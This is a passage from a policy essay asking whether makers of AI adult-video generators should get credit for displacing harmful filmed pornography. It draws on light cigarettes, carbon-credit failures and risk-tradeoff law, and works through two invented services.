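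Smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so unlike the machine, they covered the holes with their lips or fingers, inhaled more deeply and puffed more often. In 2004 Jeffrey Harris and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on more than 900,000 Americans whom researchers had followed for six years from 1982. Smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar brands were as likely to die of lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute had already concluded in 2001 that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

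The comparison with ordinary cigarettes also left out smokers who might otherwise have quit. Hilary Tindle and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had switched to light cigarettes to protect their health were roughly half as likely to have quit as people who had never used them. Those who switched may already have been less able to quit. But if switching kept some of them from quitting, it increased the harm to those smokers.

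In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that cigarette companies had deceived the public about the health risks of light cigarettes. The 2009 Act that governs e-cigarettes also bars companies from selling cigarettes as "light", "mild" or "low" unless the FDA agrees that the claim is justified. So Congress used the same law to stop one unproven displacement claim and to provide a way to test others.

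An AI company could underestimate harm by measuring it per video under ideal conditions. A test might show that its generator refuses 99% of requests for images of real people, while determined users rephrase their requests until one gets through. The figure would be accurate for the test but would overstate how well the refusals work when people use the product.

### What happened to carbon credits

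Sellers of carbon credits make displacement claims. A developer protects a forest or hands out efficient stoves, calculates how much carbon dioxide this kept out of the air, and sells that amount to a company that wants to offset its own emissions. The market has published methods, outside auditors, and a rule of *additionality*, which allows credit for a reduction only if it would not have happened anyway. AI displacement claims currently have none of these safeguards.

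*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The studies estimated the projects' actual emission reductions using randomised trials, comparison groups or published scientific values. Of the 972 million credits issued to these kinds of project, about 812 million (five in six) probably did not represent real reductions.

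| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Developers would probably have built the turbines anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners enrolled land that they already logged less than average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel this saved |
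| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted more clearing than similar land went on to suffer |
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% | Two plants made less of the gas when they could not earn credits for destroying it |

The zeros are approximate, because Probst and colleagues entered 0% wherever researchers had found no statistically significant reduction. The sample covers about a fifth of all credits issued, and the rest could be better or worse.

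Avoided deforestation is the closest to a displacement claim, because the developer sells something that did not happen. Thales West and colleagues, in papers from 2020 and 2023, compared 36 such projects with similar unprotected land. According to Probst and colleagues, those with enough data achieved only 8.2% of the reductions claimed. Another team estimated 42% for a partly overlapping group of projects. For the 26 projects both teams studied, the estimates were 10.5% and 18.5%. Careful researchers differed by almost a factor of two even though satellites can photograph a forest every few days. Satellites can't observe coerced filming, so estimates of how much harm an AI product prevented will probably vary more.

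The cookstove projects failed in a way that adult sites could easily repeat. In India, researchers randomly chose 96 of 187 households to receive an efficient stove. Those households burned no less wood than the others, and 40% of them kept using the old stove. The researchers suspected that some were also cooking larger meals. If viewers added AI video to their usual habits, the result would be the same, and a company that counted subscribers, as stove developers counted stoves, would not notice.

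Worse, giving credit for displaced harm could encourage companies to cause or tolerate more of it. Lambert Schneider's 2011 study of the HFC-23 plants suggests that the credits encouraged some of them to make more of this waste gas in order to be paid for destroying it. Suppose one company owned both a site for filmed pornography and a video generator, and earned more credit the more coerced material the generator replaced. It would have less reason to remove such material from the site before the assessor measured it.

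Still, the table does not support refusing every credit. More than two-thirds of the HFC-23 credits were real, and among cookstove projects, the method that metered fuel or stove use had the lowest risk of exaggeration. Credits were most reliable where someone measured what mattered instead of estimating it from surveys or laboratory tests.

### How an accurate comparison can mislead

Even when all of a company's figures are right, a good net result can hide large-scale harm. A net result of −1,000 injuries could come from a generator that injures 20,000 women and spares 21,000 others.

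Several companies can also claim the same displaced harm. Suppose ten generators each cause 2,000 points of harm, and together they reduce the harm from coerced filming by 3,000 points. If each company credits itself with the whole reduction, each reports a net result of −1,000 points. The ten reports add up to a reduction of 10,000 points, but total harm has risen by 17,000. Carbon markets have a rule against using the same reduction twice.

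The same thing can happen within one company over time. The first version of its product displaces some coerced video, and the company earns a credit for it. Each later version adds a little harm, perhaps by making faces more realistic, and the company points to the same credit each time. Every step looks acceptable, but the total added harm can outgrow the harm avoided, because there is only so much coerced video to displace. An assessor therefore has to deduct the credit the company has already claimed for earlier versions.

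Jones's question also includes only two choices, and one of them is the worst the industry produces. Plenty of video has willing performers. 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* reports that Lustery, which publishes videos by real couples, is adding a promise to its contracts not to replace them with AI without their consent. Someone who cares about exploitation could subscribe to a site like that.

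The more abusive the old industry, the more harm a new product can do and still pass. In the formula used earlier, a synthetic hour can do d × b points of harm before total harm starts to rise, where d is the displacement rate and b is the harm done by an hour of the older material. If d is 0.3, that allowance is 3 points when b is 10 and 15 points when b is 50. Comparisons with a careless competitor have the same weakness. The allowance should also shrink when the old industry improves. If police and payment companies halve the harm that an hour of older video does, an allowance that the assessor fixed at launch will be twice as large as it should be.

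### What it costs to refuse credit

An assessor could respond to all this by ignoring displaced harm, but if the displacement is real, that refusal has victims too.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener made the general argument in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They called the danger a policy aims to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger the policy creates a *countervailing risk*. The two risks may differ in kind, in whom they affect, or in both. If a government banned AI-generated adult video to prevent deepfakes, deepfakes would be the target risk. Continued coerced filming would be a countervailing risk of a different kind that affects different people, which Graham and Wiener called a risk transformation.

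*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) collects examples of safety measures that reduce one risk but increase another. Manufacturers treated children's pyjamas with a flame retardant that protected against fire but raised the children's risk of certain cancers. Stripping white asbestos from a building where it was doing little harm releases its fibres into the air. Sherzod Abdukadirov, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that such side effects can outweigh the risk that a safety rule removes.

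Another of their examples is a warning for both sides. After regulators banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, people turned to saccharin, which then also appeared to cause cancer. But the evidence against saccharin came mainly from rats, and in 2000 American health officials took it off their list of likely human carcinogens, so the countervailing risk was itself a conjecture.

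An American court has rejected the idea that a regulator may ignore half of a product's effects. The Environmental Protection Agency had tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. Industry groups objected that this ozone also blocks some ultraviolet light and so prevents some skin cancers and cataracts. The agency replied that the law did not let it consider a pollutant's benefits. In 1999 Judge Stephen Williams called it "bizarre" that a health law would confine the agency to "only one half of a substance's health effects". After studying the question, the agency concluded that the loss of this protection was negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air. So regulators can count a displaced harm properly and still decide against the product, though critics said the agency had given the evidence too little weight.

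Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulators should consider countervailing risks, but they object that people who do so look only for a rule's side harms, not its side benefits, which makes rules look worse than they are. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, were meant to clean the air, but they also prevented deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz see no convincing reason to expect side benefits to be rarer than side harms.

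Their argument applies to products as well as rules. An assessor who lists every deepfake a generator makes possible, but refuses to ask whether the generator also reduces coerced filming, has the same bias in reverse. But companies cannot use the argument selectively. If they want a regulator to count the coerced filming that a ban would leave in place, the regulator should also count the ban's side benefits. For example, a rule that stops generators from using real faces, aimed at deepfakes of adults, could also hinder people who extort children with fake images.

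Officials have reasons to refuse credit, just as sellers have reasons to claim it. An official who approves a generator may have to face a woman whom a user humiliated with it, but one who blocks a generator that would have reduced coerced filming will probably never meet the performers harmed by that decision. Studios and webcam sites that fear losing customers also gain if regulators ignore displacement. A stake in the answer is therefore a reason to check a claim, whoever makes it, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

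### Four ways to treat a claim

Suppose a generator adds 2,000 points of harm. Its maker says that it displaces 3,000, and independent evidence supports anything from 500 to 3,000.

| Rule | What the assessor reports |
|---|---|
| No credit | 2,000 added |
| Separate record | 2,000 added; between 500 and 3,000 displaced; nothing subtracted |
| Discounted credit | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 |
| Full netting | 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000 |

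Giving no credit for displaced harms is simple, and sellers cannot manipulate the rule. But it treats a generator that draws people away from abusive sites the same as one that does not, so it gives companies no reason to design generators that replace those sites or to study whether they do.

Recording the two figures separately keeps the information, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse the generator still needs a way to use both. Without one, the regulator may give the second figure full weight or none, depending on the politics of the day.

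Full netting gives the right answer when the evidence is good. For a generator, though, the result depends on the displacement estimate, which is the less certain of the two figures. If the five-in-six error from the carbon studies had applied to the 3,000 points, the real displacement would have been 500, and the generator would have raised total harm by 1,500.

It is better to subtract the lowest figure that independent evidence supports, which is 500 in the example, than to apply a fixed discount, such as counting only a sixth of every claim. The share of carbon credits that were real ranged from nothing to 68%, so one discount would have been too generous to wind farms and too harsh on HFC-23 plants. Companies would also learn to claim six times as much if the discount were fixed. Under the lowest-figure rule, a company that believes its product does more can pay for a better study. If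 that study raised the lower limit to 2,200, the net result would be −200.

This suggests that an assessor can record displaced harm separately for any product, with its range, and subtract the lower limit only for products that meet further conditions. Full netting would be appropriate once the range is narrow enough that subtracting either limit gives the same verdict.

### Conditions for credit

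The company first has to show additionality, meaning that the older material would have lost less of its audience without this product, after accounting for police raids, new payment rules and rival generators. A regulator who offers something in return for the credit, such as looser safeguards, must also ask whether the company would have launched the product without the reward. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the carbon study with Probst, told TUM (2024), the Technical University of Munich, that markets could limit credits to projects that are hard to finance otherwise. Companion sites are multiplying without any reward, so offering one would produce little extra displacement.

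The displacement rate also has to be measured, and hours of AI video watched don't show how much other video people stopped watching. A company that can measure that change, but not whether producers then filmed less, should get credit only for the change in viewing.

Independent evidence requires more than an outside auditor. Carbon projects had auditors, but developers typically chose and paid them, and the rules let developers pick favourable data and baselines. For an AI product, a regulator could choose the researchers, charge the company for their work and give them access to its usage records. The researchers should publish their baseline and method before the launch, when nobody knows which choices will make the product look good.

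Because of the moral limits on netting, no credit should offset harm to an identifiable person who did not agree to it. A company cannot guarantee that its filters will never fail, just as a camera maker cannot prevent voyeurism. But the company can refuse to build a product around images that cause this harm, take the precautions available, and help the people it fails. Their injuries should still be counted in full, whatever harm the product displaces elsewhere.

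Finally, the regulator should be able to withdraw the credit, for example if the older industry becomes less harmful, just as the FDA can withdraw an e-cigarette's authorisation. Since companies in this market vanish quickly, the regulator could also require an upfront deposit to pay for removing images and compensating victims.

### A fictional adult video service

Vesper, an invented service, sells AI-generated adult video. Its developers trained it on recordings of performers who agreed to that use and were paid for it. Users cannot upload photographs or name real people. Together, users watch a million hours a year.

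A university chosen by the regulator randomly gives some volunteers access to Vesper and tracks what all of them watch for three months. Both groups can use any other generator, so the trial measures only the effect of adding Vesper to a market that already has its rivals. For each hour of Vesper, people watch 0.25 to 0.55 fewer hours of filmed pornography. At least 5% of the hours they give up come from producers that courts or auditors have found to coerce performers.

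Suppose an hour of coerced video does 100 points of harm, 80 from the filming and 20 from being watched. Using the lower limit, each hour of Vesper prevents 0.25 points of the harm from being watched (0.25 × 0.05 × 20), or 250,000 points over a year. Vesper's own harm, mostly from viewers who become compulsive users, is 0.4 points an hour, or 400,000 points a year. Before counting any reduction in filming, Vesper therefore increases total harm by 150,000 points a year.

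The trial followed viewers, so it cannot show whether anyone filmed less. If coercive producers cut filming by the same percentage as their audience fell, Vesper would prevent another million points of harm. Vesper needs only 15% of that reduction to break even. The regulator therefore records a possible benefit, subtracts only the 250,000, and asks for data on producers. If audits a year later show that producers made at least 20% of that cut, the credit rises by 200,000 and Vesper's net result becomes −50,000. The regulator would have to check that a new payment rule had not caused the cut, perhaps by comparing these producers with similar ones whose viewers rarely use Vesper.

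Vesper only partly meets the conditions. People who knowingly watch coerced material are unlikely to let a university record their viewing, so the trial's 5% figure could be wrong for the viewers who matter most. Testers also find that a few requests in every 10,000 produce a recognisable celebrity. Vesper has to fix this, remove the images and report the number, and it cannot use the 250,000 points to excuse them. If a later version let users upload a face, the credit would lapse on the day of its release.

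### A fictional "nudify" service

The second invented service turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude image. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual Abuse* reports experts' warnings that such apps can lead to life-threatening harassment. The invented company replies that its customers would otherwise steal real nude photographs or use threats to get them, and that a fake is less harmful than a real one.

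Additionality already looks doubtful. Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'*, describes how Jodie, a British woman, discovered that her best friend had posted her photographs on Reddit, where other men were also asking strangers to undress women digitally. There is no sign that all these men would have become thieves or blackmailers without the software. Most of them probably had an ordinary photograph and an easy way to misuse it.

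Researchers also couldn't measure the displacement rate properly, because an ethics committee would never let them give randomly chosen men a tool for making nude images of women they know. They could only survey users, who have a strong incentive to say they would otherwise have done something worse.

Suppose the company's claim is true for some of them. The service makes 50,000 images a year, each of a different woman, and prevents 1,000 thefts of real photographs. If a theft does 60 times as much harm as a fake, the service removes 60,000 units of harm and adds 50,000. Full netting would count it as an improvement. It would still fail the condition on identifiable people, because the women in the images did not consent and making those images is the whole purpose of the service. With Vesper, a filter failed, but filtering out the harmful images here would leave no product.

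Withdrawing a credit later would not help the 50,000 women either, since other people may have saved the images. Regulators also cannot count on the courts to deter users while the service stays open. Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, says that sharing such images is already illegal in Britain but that very few offenders are convicted.

The company could instead build a product that checked each customer's identity and made sexual images only of that customer, so nobody would appear in an image without agreeing to it. The company could then no longer make its argument about theft, because a man who wanted pictures of a colleague would have no use for this product.
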